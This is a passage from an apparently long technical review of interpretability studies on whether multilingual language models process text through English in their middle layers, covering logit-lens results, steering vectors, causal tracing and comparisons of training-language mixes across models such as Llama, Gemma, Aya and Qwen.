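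Lindsey and colleagues find that English still has a special position in the connections to the output. The shared features for "say something large" act more strongly and directly on the English words "large" and "big" than on their counterparts in other languages, which depend more on language-specific features. The English quotation-mark features mainly suppress other features that would have held back the English word and favoured another language, and do little to promote the English word themselves. The researchers therefore call English "the default output", meaning the language the model produces when no other features interfere.

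These stronger links to English words fit the proposal by Wendler and colleagues that English tokens lie closer to the shared concepts, so the logit lens returns English even though the model isn't translating. This could also explain why the English word "big" appeared inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a Chinese prompt. Nobody has traced these circuits in Llama-2, though. The tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers try, and the published cases are successes. It also doesn't explain attention, which seems to be involved in the step from "opposite" to "large" in the French circuit.

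### Controlling the output language

If English is the default, a model needs something to steer it towards another language, and this sometimes fails. Llama-2-70B answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of its Indonesian neurons to their average on Indonesian text, the share rose to 99%. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97%, although the quality of the answers fell slightly. They also made the model answer a Spanish question in fluent Chinese by switching off its Spanish neurons and activating its Chinese ones, though the answer began with the English word "Time".

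Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, looked for the layers responsible in Qwen-3 and BLOOM. They decoded each layer's tokens into words, used a classifier to identify the language, and measured the similarity between hidden states of translated prompts. In the 64-layer Qwen-3-32B, English is the most probable decoded language until about layer 55. From layer 6 to layer 55, hidden states for English prompts and their Spanish or French translations have a cosine similarity of about 0.99, and those for English and Hindi just under 0.9. After that, the similarity falls a little and the target language becomes more probable. In BLOOM-7.1B, the probability of English stays below 0.1 throughout, and the similarity between English and Arabic prompts drops to 0.36 in the last layers. BLOOM's early layers also gave high probabilities for Japanese, although its training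 data contained no Japanese, so the languages decoded from those layers may not be reliable.

They then fine-tuned only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B and only the last layer of BLOOM, about 5% and 7% of the parameters. The training set had 2,000 examples from business subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with reasoning written in the language of the question. The table gives results on the other MMLU subjects, with the instructions in English and the question in another language:

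| Layers fine-tuned | Qwen, right language | Qwen, accuracy | BLOOM, right language | BLOOM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 29.5% | 22.3% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 99.9% | 33.7% |
| Last one or two | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.7% | 21.1% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

Qwen's low starting figure is partly a matter of convention, because a user who gives instructions in English may well want an answer in English. When prompts were entirely in the other language, Qwen answered in that language 45% of the time on MMLU and 81% on a reading test, which is still poor.

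The fine-tuning shows that changing the last layers of a model is enough to correct its output language, but not that the language is normally determined there, since the last layers can override earlier ones. In Qwen, the tuned layers come well after layer 55, where the target language began to rise. Tamo and colleagues froze the middle layers during fine-tuning, so those layers must compute the same hidden states for the same prompt as before. The unchanged similarity between languages in those layers, which they report as evidence that they had isolated language control, therefore follows from the freezing.

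Whether a few identifiable units control the output language is still in dispute. *Language Defaults Before Content* followed up its patches with interventions on small sets of features. At the layer where a full vector switched 76 to 97% of outputs to English, none of the three feature-based interventions raised the share of English outputs above its normal 0 to 5%. For closely related pairs such as Nynorsk and Swedish, a small set of features captured most of the difference between the languages, although the patches had hardly changed which of the two the model wrote. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) argues more generally that being able to decode a language from a hidden state doesn't mean that the model uses that information.

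The successful interventions on Llama-2's neurons and Claude's features were much larger. Tang and colleagues changed thousands of neurons across all layers, and Lindsey and colleagues replaced a group of features that they had traced to the answer. The newer study changed only a few features at one layer and one token position, so other layers and positions could make up for the loss.

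## Generated sentences and steering in Llama 3.1, Mixtral, Gemma 2 and Aya

Translation and gap-filling prompts have one right answer, usually a noun, whereas ordinary text allows many continuations and contains many words such as "the" and "of". Schut and colleagues therefore ran the logit lens on whole sentences generated by Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8×22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, then tried to change the sentences with steering vectors. They conclude that these models choose the main words of a sentence in a space close to English.

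### Counting words that pass through English

The prompts come from 72 target words, mostly everyday words such as "bus" and "sister". For each word, GPT-4o wrote ten sentence openings in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected them. A good opening leaves the model a choice. For example, "She took a" can continue with "bus" or "walk", whereas "money" is almost the only way to continue "He went to the bank to withdraw". Each model generated 720 sentences from such openings.

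For every generated word, the researchers decoded the hidden states with the logit lens and gave GPT-4o the English words that appeared. GPT-4o picked the closest one and graded the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exact translation). Words graded 4 (close synonym) or higher counted as passing through English. In the examples they gave GPT-4o, Dutch "bleek" ("turned out") scores 5 against "turned", while "vaas" ("vase") scores 3 against "vessel". They checked 100 of the grades by hand.

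| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The figures for single languages have a margin of one percentage point either way. Gemma 2 has the highest share in every language. Aya 23 has the lowest average, though Llama 3.1 is lower in Dutch.

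The counting rule is lenient because one match anywhere in the list of decoded words is enough. Longer lists are more likely to contain a coincidental match, and the rule does not correct for this. Giving GPT-4o the list for a different word would show how often it finds a match by chance. The researchers also kept cases where a model drifted into English despite a non-English prompt, which may have raised some of the shares.

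The rule also detects only English. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports that the 8B version of Aya 23 activates several related languages during translation, while Llama 3 relies on a single pivot. If Aya reached a Dutch word through German, Aya's English share would fall, but the model would be no more neutral.

Words with the same spelling in both languages cause another problem. If a model writes "water" in Dutch and the lens returns "water", nobody can tell which language the middle layers favoured. In their charts, Schut and colleagues mark the part of each share that such words could explain, but the percentages in the table don't separate it out. Of the 75 target words in their appendix, they count 14 in Dutch and 16 in French that match the English spelling, and none in German. The German count is zero because of capital letters, since "Bank", "Bus", "Hand", "Radio" and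 several others differ from English only in the first letter. If they applied the same rule to the generated text, the correction for German is too small.

This problem doesn't arise in Mandarin, which has a different script. The four models rank in the same order in Mandarin, and the gap between Gemma 2 and Aya 23 is 30 points, compared with 20 on average. Shared spellings therefore can't explain the difference between the models.

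### Nouns, verbs and small words

When Llama 3.1 continued one French sentence about a boat gliding over the water, the lens returned "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but no English versions of "du" and "le". In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared in the lens several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("grow"). Schut and colleagues suggest that the model may plan words ahead in English.

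Across all the sentences, nouns and verbs often passed through English. Prepositions, determiners and conjunctions seldom did in Aya 23 and Llama 3.1. The paper concludes that language models in general process these function words in the language of the prompt, but the shares of words that passed through English in Mixtral and Gemma 2 don't fit that. If half of the words Gemma 2 generates are function words, a total of 70% would require at least 40% of them to pass through English, even if every other word did.

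Part of the difference between kinds of words may come from how they are matched to English tokens. French "du" means "of the", so no single English token translates it, while "lac" translates exactly as "lake". The choice of function word can also depend on the grammar of the output language, which an English equivalent wouldn't help the model work out.

*Language Defaults Before Content* found English function words during translation into Norwegian Nynorsk. This doesn't contradict the low shares for such words, because the study counted them as a group, whether or not they matched the word the model was about to write. Before the function words peaked, the probability on Latin-alphabet tokens rose from about 50% at layer 15 to 81% at layer 17 and 94% at layer 19.

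### Language mix or model size

Schut and colleagues offer two explanations for the differences between the models. One is that a model trained on more languages relies less on English. Ranking the models by the paper's counts of training languages gives the same order as the table. But a random ranking of four models would match one time in 24, and the counts are doubtful, since Gemma 2 was trained on more than English.

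The differences within each model also fit this explanation badly. The researchers mark Llama 3.1 as trained on French and German but not on Dutch or Mandarin, and its shares are lower in Dutch and Mandarin. In Aya 23, Dutch is one of the 23 training languages and has the highest share of the four languages.

The researchers note that French and German are well represented in both Mixtral and Llama 3.1, yet Mixtral's shares are 6 and 13 points higher. They therefore suggest that size matters too, because a smaller model has less room for separate representations of each language. But size can't be the whole explanation either, because Aya 23 has half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 and still passes fewer words through English. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 39 billion of its 141 billion parameters for any given token. It is smaller than Llama 3.1, as the size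 explanation requires, if only those 39 billion are counted, but twice as large if all 141 billion are.

Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model suggests the opposite effect of size, since the larger model shared more of its features across languages. The two results can both be right because Anthropic measured sharing between languages, not closeness to English. Together, though, they don't support a simple rule that larger models keep languages further apart.

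These four models can't separate the explanations, because they also differ in tokenizer, training data and fine-tuning. Comparing the 8B and 35B versions of Aya 23, or the three sizes of Gemma 2, would vary the size while keeping the languages roughly the same. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) instead compares models with different proportions of English in their training text. As the proportion of English grew, the overlap between the features of other languages and those of English rose from 77% to 84%. This supports some role for the language mix, though feature overlap is a different measure from Schut and colleagues' share of words.

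### A decoded word that never reaches the output

Finding "lake" in a middle layer doesn't show that later layers use it to write "lac". Some of the words in Schut and colleagues' data had no visible effect on the output. While Llama 3.1 was writing a Dutch sentence about a woman who enjoys shopping and chatting with her friends, the lens returned the Dutch for "porn film" and a vulgar word for genitals, both unrelated to the sentence.

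Such words were most frequent in Llama 3.1, at 18.4% for Dutch compared with 6.3% for English, 8.1% for German and 11.3% for French. Meta safety-trained Llama 3.1 in eight languages, including English, German and French but not Dutch, and the researchers suggest this is connected to the higher Dutch figure. But Mandarin is not among the eight either, and its figure is only 7.2%. The researchers also suggest that these hidden words could make a model easier to manipulate into harmful answers, but they did not test this.

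The choice of lens matters here too, because Bayazit and colleagues decoded much less English on open-ended text with other probes. Changing the hidden states and observing the output avoids the need to choose a probe.

### How steering vectors work

A steering vector changes the hidden state while the model generates text:

h(j) ← h(j) + γ · v(j)

Here v(j) is the vector for layer j and γ sets how strongly to apply it. To make a vector for love, a researcher can run the model on texts about love and texts about hate, then subtract the hidden states for the hate texts from those for the love texts. This largely cancels out what the two groups have in common, such as being in English. For a word without an opposite, such as "thermodynamics", Schut and colleagues subtracted the hidden states of a general set of sentences.

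The steering experiments combined a topic vector, which pushes the model towards a word such as "animal", with a language vector (for example, hidden states for Dutch minus those for English), which pushes it to write in the desired language. Steering counted as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and didn't become repetitive or nonsensical.

Topic vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even better than those from sentences in the language the model was writing in. These success rates appear only in a chart. The researchers chose the steering strengths using five words held out from the test, which gave γ = 5 for the topic and γ = 10 for the language, and reported results for the best layers. On average, steering worked in 20 to 40% of the layers, and the English vectors depended least on the choice of layer.

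The researchers count this as evidence against a language-neutral space, but that assumes every language gives an equally good vector. English may give better ones. Llama 3.1 splits the English target words into 1.39 tokens on average and the Dutch ones into 2.09, while Mixtral uses 1.31 tokens for English and 3.52 for Mandarin. A word spread over several tokens may give a less clear difference between the two sets of sentences. The models have also read more English, so their hidden states may separate topics more cleanly for English sentences.

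The vectors for one topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. That is the value one would get if each vector consisted of a shared part of length 2 and a part of its own of length 1, with the separate parts at right angles to each other:

cosine = (2 · 2) / (√5 · √5) = 4/5 = 0.8

The part of the topic vectors that differs between languages could hold English-specific information that the model needs, or it could be noise. If it is noise, and English sentences produce less of it, an English vector would work better even in a language-neutral space. Adding the corresponding language vectors made the topic vectors more similar, so at least some of the difference reflects the language of the sentences rather than noise.

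### The same fact in two languages

Schut and colleagues also used prompts about capital cities, such as "The capital of Canada is", with translations into the other languages. To find where a model holds the answer, they used causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for "Canada" until the model no longer gave "Ottawa", then put back one hidden state from the undamaged run and measured how much of the probability of "Ottawa" returned:

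effect = p(Ottawa | one state restored) − p(Ottawa | noise only)

In all four models, the effect was concentrated at the country's name in the middle layers and at a later point where the model seems to retrieve the capital. The layers were similar across languages. But a model can use different vectors for different languages at the same layers, so this result can't show that the languages share a representation of the fact.

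For that they mixed the hidden states from two prompts:

h = α · h(Dutch prompt) + (1 − α) · h(English prompt)

If both languages share a component that represents Ottawa, the mixing would leave it intact, as in the averaging test by Dumas and colleagues. For most models, accuracy with the mixtures fell between the accuracies in the two languages. The researchers take this as evidence that the two languages share a representation of the fact.

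This test is easier to pass than the averaging test. "Ottawa" is the same word in English, Dutch and German, so two unrelated states that each favour the token "Ottawa" would still favour it when mixed. The researchers also tested pairs with Mandarin, which are harder because the name is written in a different script.

All four models were more likely to answer in English than in any other language. Gemma 2's next most likely languages were German, French and Dutch, in that order, while Mixtral was about as likely to answer in German as in French. Schut and colleagues see this as further support for an English-centred space, but it would also happen in a space merely tilted towards English, as in the invented example of "flower" and "花". The mixture would then come out in English because English words are the easiest to produce, whichever language the model had used to find the capital.

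### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model places inputs with the same meaning close together in its middle layers, whether they are in different languages, in code or arithmetic, or even in images and sound. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience, in which a hub in the brain's anterior temporal lobe combines information from areas that each handle one sense. The hypothesis has two parts:

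similarity(x, its translation) > similarity(x, an unrelated text)

p(next word in the dominant language) > p(next word in the input language)

The first part compares hidden states directly by cosine similarity. The second uses the logit lens and applies to the middle layers of a model with a dominant language.

To test the first part, they used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and four models: Llama-2, Llama-3, BLOOM and Baichuan2, the last of which they treat as dominated by Chinese. Translations had more similar representations than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true even for BLOOM, which has no dominant language. For the second part, they gave 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3. Between about layers 17 and 31, the English translation of the next token was more probable than the Chinese token itself. The English phase therefore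 appears when a model reads ordinary text as well as word lists. Like Schut and colleagues, they relied on the logit lens for this.

Their steering test for languages used the difference between the hidden states for "Good" and "Bad", or for the Spanish or Chinese equivalents, to make Llama-3's continuations more positive or more negative. The table gives the average sentiment of continuations of 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts, where a higher number is more positive:

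| Text | No steering | Negative, own language | Negative, English | Positive, own language | Positive, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that English vectors are about as effective as vectors in the language of the text, but the effects are too small to be strong evidence for this. Every change is smaller than the standard deviation over the ten runs with that vector (0.026 to 0.040), and the Chinese vector for positive sentiment made the text more negative. An average over ten runs varies less than a single run, so the largest change, from 0.143 to 0.175 with Spanish words, is probably real. But the data are hardly enough to tell whether English and Spanish vectors work equally well, and they don't reproduce the advantage for English that Schut and colleagues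 report.

Some of their experiments outside language had much larger effects. In sums such as "4=1+3", they added the difference between the hidden states for the English words "two" and "three" just before the last number. With a strong enough vector, the models wrote "4=1+2+1" in more than 90% of cases. They take the extra "+1" as a sign that the change affected the model's reasoning, but the model could also have added it after reading the "2" it had just written.

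Researchers showed pictures of two colours to Chameleon, a model that processes both images and text. They replaced the hidden states for one colour with a vector made from the English words for that colour and a different one. When asked which colours were in the picture, the model named the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of cases at best. This is harder to explain away as a simple boost to the new word, which would probably have spoiled the other answer as well. It suggests that the model represents images in a space that English words can act on, at least for colours.

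Wu and colleagues also recognised that an English steering vector could work in Spanish without any shared intermediate representation. Models often arrange the vocabularies of different languages in similar ways, so the difference between the token vectors for "Good" and "Bad" may be close to the difference between those for "Bueno" and "Malo". Wu and colleagues therefore took the vectors for this test from hidden states instead of the unembedding matrix, though hidden states may still carry over some of the same arrangement.

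### Steering from languages other than English

Later studies suggest that English is not the only language that yields useful steering vectors. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) computed vectors for figures of speech in one language and applied them in others. The vectors raised the average rate at which models produced the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%, and the average rose for 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. In Ministral, vectors from every source language helped on average in the others. A vector from German produced an English metaphor, and one from Chinese made an English text ironic. These results are what one would expect if several languages share a representation of irony or metaphor. But some languages were better sources than others, and the best sources were not necessarily the languages that responded most to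 steering.

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared English-only sentiment vectors with vectors that combine several languages, testing 11 languages in three model families. In Gemma-3, the combined vectors improved steering in languages with little training text, such as Hausa and Sundanese, and did little harm in others. In Llama-3.2, they helped in Icelandic and Estonian but not enough in Javanese and Sundanese, even though the vectors from different languages were closely aligned. So a high cosine similarity, like the 0.8 in Schut and colleagues' study, doesn't guarantee that a vector will work equally well in every language.

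Schut and colleagues try to reconcile their results with the idea of a neutral space by distinguishing the concepts a model encodes from those it uses. A model may encode several versions of a concept but use only one when it writes. They suggest that single-word tests reveal more about what the model encodes, and their own sentence tests more about what it uses. Steering shows that later layers respond to an English-derived vector, but it adds something the unsteered model didn't have, so it can't show that the model would have gone through English on its own.

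A more direct test of whether the models normally use English representations would be to remove the English part of a hidden state during an ordinary run and check whether the Dutch or French word still appears. For Gemma 2, where the lens shows an English counterpart for 70% of the words, this test could show how many of those counterparts are needed to produce the words.

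## How the mix of training languages changes the intermediate language

The logit lens finds an English counterpart for more of Gemma 2's output words than Aya 23's, which suggests that training on more languages weakens the English phase. But the two models also differ in many other ways. For a closer comparison, Zhong and colleagues took one continued-pretraining model and one balanced model of about the same size for each of four languages, then ran the logit lens on all eight and on Llama-2.

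| Language | Continued-pretraining model | Starting point | Text added | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Swallow, 13B | Llama-2 | 90% Japanese, 10% English | LLM-jp-3, 13B |
| Chinese | ChineseLLaMA2, 13B | Llama-2 | Chinese only | Baichuan2, 13B |
| French | Claire-Mistral, 7B | Mistral | French only | Lucie, 7B |
| Arabic | SambaLingo, 7B | Llama-2 | 75% Arabic, 25% English | Jais, 6.7B |

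### Filling gaps in the specialised language

Zhong and colleagues took their word list from a database that contrasts Japanese and Chinese vocabulary. They picked 166 words with the same meaning but different written forms in the two languages, such as 準備 and 准备 ("preparation"), and used GPT-4 to translate them into the other languages.

Many of these words take several tokens, so Zhong and colleagues score a word by the product of its token probabilities:

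P(word at layer j) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Each p is the probability the logit lens assigns at layer j to one token of the word, when the prompt includes the word's earlier tokens.

Some models have no token for 准 and write it as three byte tokens. Suppose the lens gives these tokens probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and gives 备 a probability of 0.9. The word 准备 then scores 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15. If "preparation" is split into "prepar" at 0.3 and "ation" at 0.9, it scores 0.27. Both first tokens are equally likely, but the English word scores nearly twice as high because it has fewer tokens.

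In the gap-filling test, the prompt is entirely in the language the model specialises in. One Japanese prompt describes "the art of sound that can be heard" and leaves out the word being described, 音楽 ("music"). Llama-2 used English as an intermediate language in all four languages. The continued-pretraining models showed their specialised language from early layers, but most still relied mainly on English. The balanced models mostly used their specialised language from early layers and very little English.

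Lucie was the exception, sometimes giving the English word a higher probability than the French one. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to their word list, in which some of the English answers are also French words. Arabic answers had low probabilities, perhaps because GPT-4 supplied the Arabic words and nobody on the team could check them.

Tests with Japanese prompts can't show whether the latent language depends on the prompt's language or the model's main language. Jais was trained on more English than Arabic, yet it used little English as an intermediate language on Arabic prompts. This suggests that the latent language depends on the prompt's language as well as the most common training language, at least once the model has learned enough of the prompt's language.

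### Translation and the "probabilistic cascade"

Zhong and colleagues tested translation with English, French, Japanese and Chinese as both source and target languages, and gave four solved examples in each prompt. They treated French as similar to English, and Chinese as similar to Japanese.

In both Japanese models, Japanese became more probable in the later middle layers when the target language was closer to Japanese, and it appeared earlier when the source language was closer to Japanese. When the models were asked to translate French "préparation" into Chinese, the middle layers of Llama-2 returned "prepar", those of LLM-jp-3 returned Japanese 準備, and those of Swallow returned both. The Chinese models showed the same pattern with Chinese instead of Japanese.

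Zhong and colleagues call the pattern in the balanced models a probabilistic cascade. The probability of a language close to the source rises and falls, then the probability of a language close to the target does the same, and finally the probability of the target language rises. A French-to-Chinese translation in LLM-jp-3 would go through English and Japanese before reaching Chinese. The researchers also found the cascade in Baichuan2. The French models behaved differently. Claire-Mistral gave French a low probability in the middle layers whatever the prompt's languages, while Lucie gave it a higher one.

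The cascade looks like a chain of translations, but a hidden state could produce it by moving steadily in one direction. Take two-number vectors again, with the concept first and the language second. In an invented model that has learned mainly English and Japanese, let "music" be (1.2, 1), Japanese 音楽 (1.1, −0.5) and Chinese 音乐 (0.8, −1). The hidden state keeps a concept value of 3 while its language value falls:

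| Hidden state | "music" | 音楽 | 音乐 | The lens returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 | English |
| (3, −1) | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 | Japanese |
| (3, −2) | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.4 | Chinese |
| (3, −3) | 0.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | Chinese |

Japanese leads at the halfway point because its token lies between the other two on the language axis, not because the model translates anything into Japanese. An earlier study by much the same team, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), fits this account. It found that only a small number of dimensions changed as the hidden states moved from the latent language to the target language, and that those dimensions were closely tied to language identity.

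The similarity rule doesn't explain one result in the earlier study. Swallow gave Japanese a higher probability when translating Chinese into French than when translating French into Chinese. The researchers suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but they couldn't verify this.

Shared characters may account for part of the similarity effect. The Japanese and Chinese words in the list differ, but some pairs start with the same character, as 音楽 and 音乐 do. If a model writes one character per token, the two words have the same p₁, so anything that raises the probability of the Chinese word's first token also raises the Japanese word's score. Japanese would then look more active when the target is Chinese.

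### Questions about "our country"

If the middle layers lean towards English, they might also lean towards facts about English-speaking countries. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions, in five languages, whose answers depend on the country. They paired each language with one country: the United States, Japan, China, France or Saudi Arabia.

They first asked each model questions that named the country, such as what the highest mountain is in the United States (in English) and in Japan (in Japanese). They kept the model's two answers as references, then replaced the country with "our country" and tracked the probability of both reference answers through the layers.

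When the question was in English, Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp-3 all favoured the American answer. When it was in Japanese, Llama-2 still favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers and moved towards the Japanese one only near the end. The two Japanese models, Swallow and LLM-jp-3, leaned towards the Japanese answer from earlier layers. The trends were similar for Chinese, French and Arabic.

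One prompt asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country". The middle layers of Llama-2 first gave English as the answer, then Japanese, but the final output was 英語 ("English"). Swallow and LLM-jp-3 reached 日本語 ("Japanese") much earlier.

The averages are harder to interpret than this example because the American reference answer is in English and the Japanese one is in Japanese. If a model knew the right mountain but represented it in English, it would give 富士山 a low probability, and the probability it gave "Mount Fuji" would not be counted. The curves therefore mix a preference for English words with a preference for American facts. Tracking the Japanese answer in English as well would separate the two. The official-language example does show a preference for American facts, since Llama-2 answered in the right language but about the wrong country.

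"Our country" is also ambiguous in English, French and Arabic, which are each used in many countries. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they chose only one country per language and that 49 questions are few. Because the reference answers came from the models, they could be wrong without affecting the curves.

In their 2024 study, Zhong and colleagues asked models in which month the new school term starts in Japan (April). They report that on questions like this, the middle layers first favour an answer that suits the culture of the latent language, and later layers correct it. Because the question names the country, ambiguity can't explain the result, though the evidence comes from a small set of questions.

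### Related languages in Aya 23

Aya 23 is not specialised in a single language. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compared the 8B version with Llama 3.1 (8B) and with Chinese-LLaMA-2 (7B), which is Llama-2 trained further on Chinese. It used 54 word-translation tasks, with word lists that Dumas and colleagues had built for their patching experiments. For each of 13 languages, it measured the area under the language's probability curve across the layers.

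In the English-to-Chinese task, several languages were active in layers 20 to 27 of Aya 23, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English was still the strongest. In Llama 3.1, English was the strongest in nearly all layers, and Chinese appeared only in the last ones. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese was the strongest in most layers, while English weakened towards the end and Japanese stayed steady.

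English is the source language here, so the prompt could explain why English appears in the middle layers of Aya 23. But over all 54 tasks, English was still significantly more probable than the other languages, and the researchers accept that this only partly supports their idea that Aya 23 draws on many languages.

The paper reports a statistically significant difference from Llama 3.1 for eight of the 13 languages but names only seven: German, Russian, Chinese, Spanish, Japanese, Korean and Italian. Aya 23's training languages include all seven, and most have no special relation to one another, so the list also fits a simpler explanation, that Aya 23 gives more probability to any language it handles well. The Japanese in the English-to-Chinese task is better evidence that relatedness matters, though the same doubt about shared characters applies.

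The output language significantly affected the curves of 12 of the 13 languages, and the input language significantly affected those of seven. Both languages also play a role in the cascade, but at different depths.

Chinese-LLaMA-2 used more Chinese than Zhong and colleagues' gap-filling test might suggest, since most of the continued-pretraining models in that test relied on English. The results may not conflict, because the translation task asked for Chinese output and used a smaller model that had been instruction-tuned in Chinese. The model's developers had also added 20,000 tokens to its vocabulary, which could make Chinese words easier for the lens to find.

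The Aya researchers also replaced a quarter, half or three quarters of the words in French and Chinese sentences with words from another language, and compared which feed-forward neurons were most active. In all three models, the French-based mixtures shared more neurons with one another than the Chinese-based ones did. This was true in 31 of 32 layers of Chinese-LLaMA-2, despite its training on Chinese. The researchers conclude that script and relatedness matter more here than the training data. However, the average differences were tiny (0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1), and the design favored French because three of its five partner languages (English, Spanish and Italian) share its alphabet.

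### English or Chinese in Qwen

Takase and Honda estimate that English is the main training language of Alibaba's Qwen models, with Chinese a clear second. Logit-lens results for several Qwen versions differ on whether the middle layers favour English or Chinese.

The strongest evidence for English comes from Qwen 3 32B. Tamo and colleagues gave it prompts in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and found that English was the most probable decoded language until late in the model. They did not test Chinese prompts, for which the results of Zhong and colleagues suggest the decoded text would contain the most Chinese.

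*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* found that, on Japanese, Qwen 3 moved towards English at earlier layers than the Japanese models Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. Many of Qwen 3's decoded tokens were Chinese, so Chinese seems to play some part in Qwen's middle layers too, but nobody has measured how large a part. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found no English phase in Qwen 1.5 when it labelled product reviews. The difference between the two Qwen results could come from the model version or the task.

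Further training seems to alter the late layers more than the middle ones. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on Korean data with different language mixes and measured the probability of Korean tokens at each layer. On one set of test questions, Korean tokens had a visible share of the probability in the late layers of the model trained on a mixture of languages. On another set, where that model also wrote less Korean, the share almost disappeared. The middle layers showed no clear difference, but the test counted only Korean tokens, so it would have missed a shift from English to Chinese there.

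The choice of lens can decide the answer for Qwen. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used the Jacobian lens, the method that had found "big" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a Chinese prompt. Its researchers fitted one copy of the lens on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states of Qwen3.5-9B. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English-fitted lens returned "London" and the Chinese-fitted one 伦敦. The two lenses had different top tokens on most of the 80 prompts:

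| Layer of Qwen3.5-9B | Different top token | Same main feature behind the top token |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80% | 26% |
| 24 | 66% | 70% |
| 26 | 51% | 75% |
| 29 | 62% | 70% |

From layer 24 onwards, the two lenses mostly relied on the same feature of the hidden state, even though they often returned different words. That fits the idea that the hidden state encodes the concept and the lens determines the word. At layer 21, the lenses usually relied on different features, so the concept may be less clear there.

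The finding makes English tokens in a fitted lens weaker evidence that a model computes in English, and this includes the evidence from Claude. It wouldn't undermine the result of the Claude intervention, where changing the English components changed the Chinese answer. The plain logit lens involves no fitting, so the choice of texts can't affect it, though its unembedding matrix was trained on the model's own mix of languages.

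The text that Qwen models write doesn't show which language their middle layers use either. Takase and Honda had models solve school mathematics problems while reasoning in English or in Chinese. The 32B versions of Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 did at least as well in Chinese as in English. These models can therefore write out their reasoning in Chinese, but their middle layers could still pass through English as they do so. A direct test would be to have them translate between two other languages, such as French to Russian, and score both the English and the Chinese word in the middle layers.

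### Gemma 3

*Language Defaults Before Content* found that in Gemma 3, English function words peaked in the middle layers during translation into Norwegian. Chinese output followed the same pattern as Russian, and Chinese characters stayed improbable until layer 24 of 34. Tokens that occur in only one of two closely related languages, such as Swedish and Nynorsk, also began to separate only at layer 24.

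Google trained Gemma 3 on more multilingual text than Gemma 2, but Gemma 3 still has an English phase. The study did not test Gemma 2, so we can't tell whether the phase shrank.

### Why released models can't isolate the language mix

The three Japanese-capable models in Zhong and colleagues' 2024 study are closely matched for released models. Each has 13 billion parameters, 40 layers and 5,120-dimensional hidden states, but they differ in several other ways. The last two columns below are rough estimates from the language shares and token counts in the paper, and Swallow's totals include Llama-2's training data.

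| Model | Vocabulary | Training tokens | English tokens | Japanese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 32,000 | 2,000 billion | 1,794 billion | 2 billion |
| Swallow | 43,176 | 2,000 + 100 billion | 1,804 billion | 92 billion |
| LLM-jp v2.0 | 96,867 | 300 billion | 150 billion | 150 billion |

LLM-jp showed almost no English in its middle layers on the Japanese repetition and gap-filling tasks. The lower share of English in its training data could explain this, but so could the much smaller amount of English text, about a twelfth of Llama-2's. Its vocabulary is also three times as large, which probably gives more Japanese words a vector of their own. And it learned both languages together, whereas Swallow learned Japanese after its weights had adapted to English.

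Only about 4% of all the text Swallow was trained on was Japanese, yet Japanese was clearly visible in its middle layers, so the overall share of training text can't fully explain the intermediate language. Either recent training counts for more than early training, 92 billion tokens is enough whatever the share, or the added tokens made Japanese easier to detect with the lens. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

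In most other comparisons, the models also differ in size. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* compared two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on 50 reading questions in several languages and found that hidden states in the middle layers were more alike across languages in the 3B version than in the 32B one. The same held for Gemma. A small English-dominated model and a large balanced one could therefore differ in their middle layers for reasons unrelated to the mix of training languages. Training also varies, since some of the models in these studies are base models and others have been instruction-tuned, in one language or in many.

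Comparing checkpoints of a single model avoids some of these problems, but Bayazit and colleagues found that two probes rarely agreed on the top language in OLMo-2 and Apertus. Cleaner evidence has to come from training several models that differ only in their training text.

### Experiments that change only the training text

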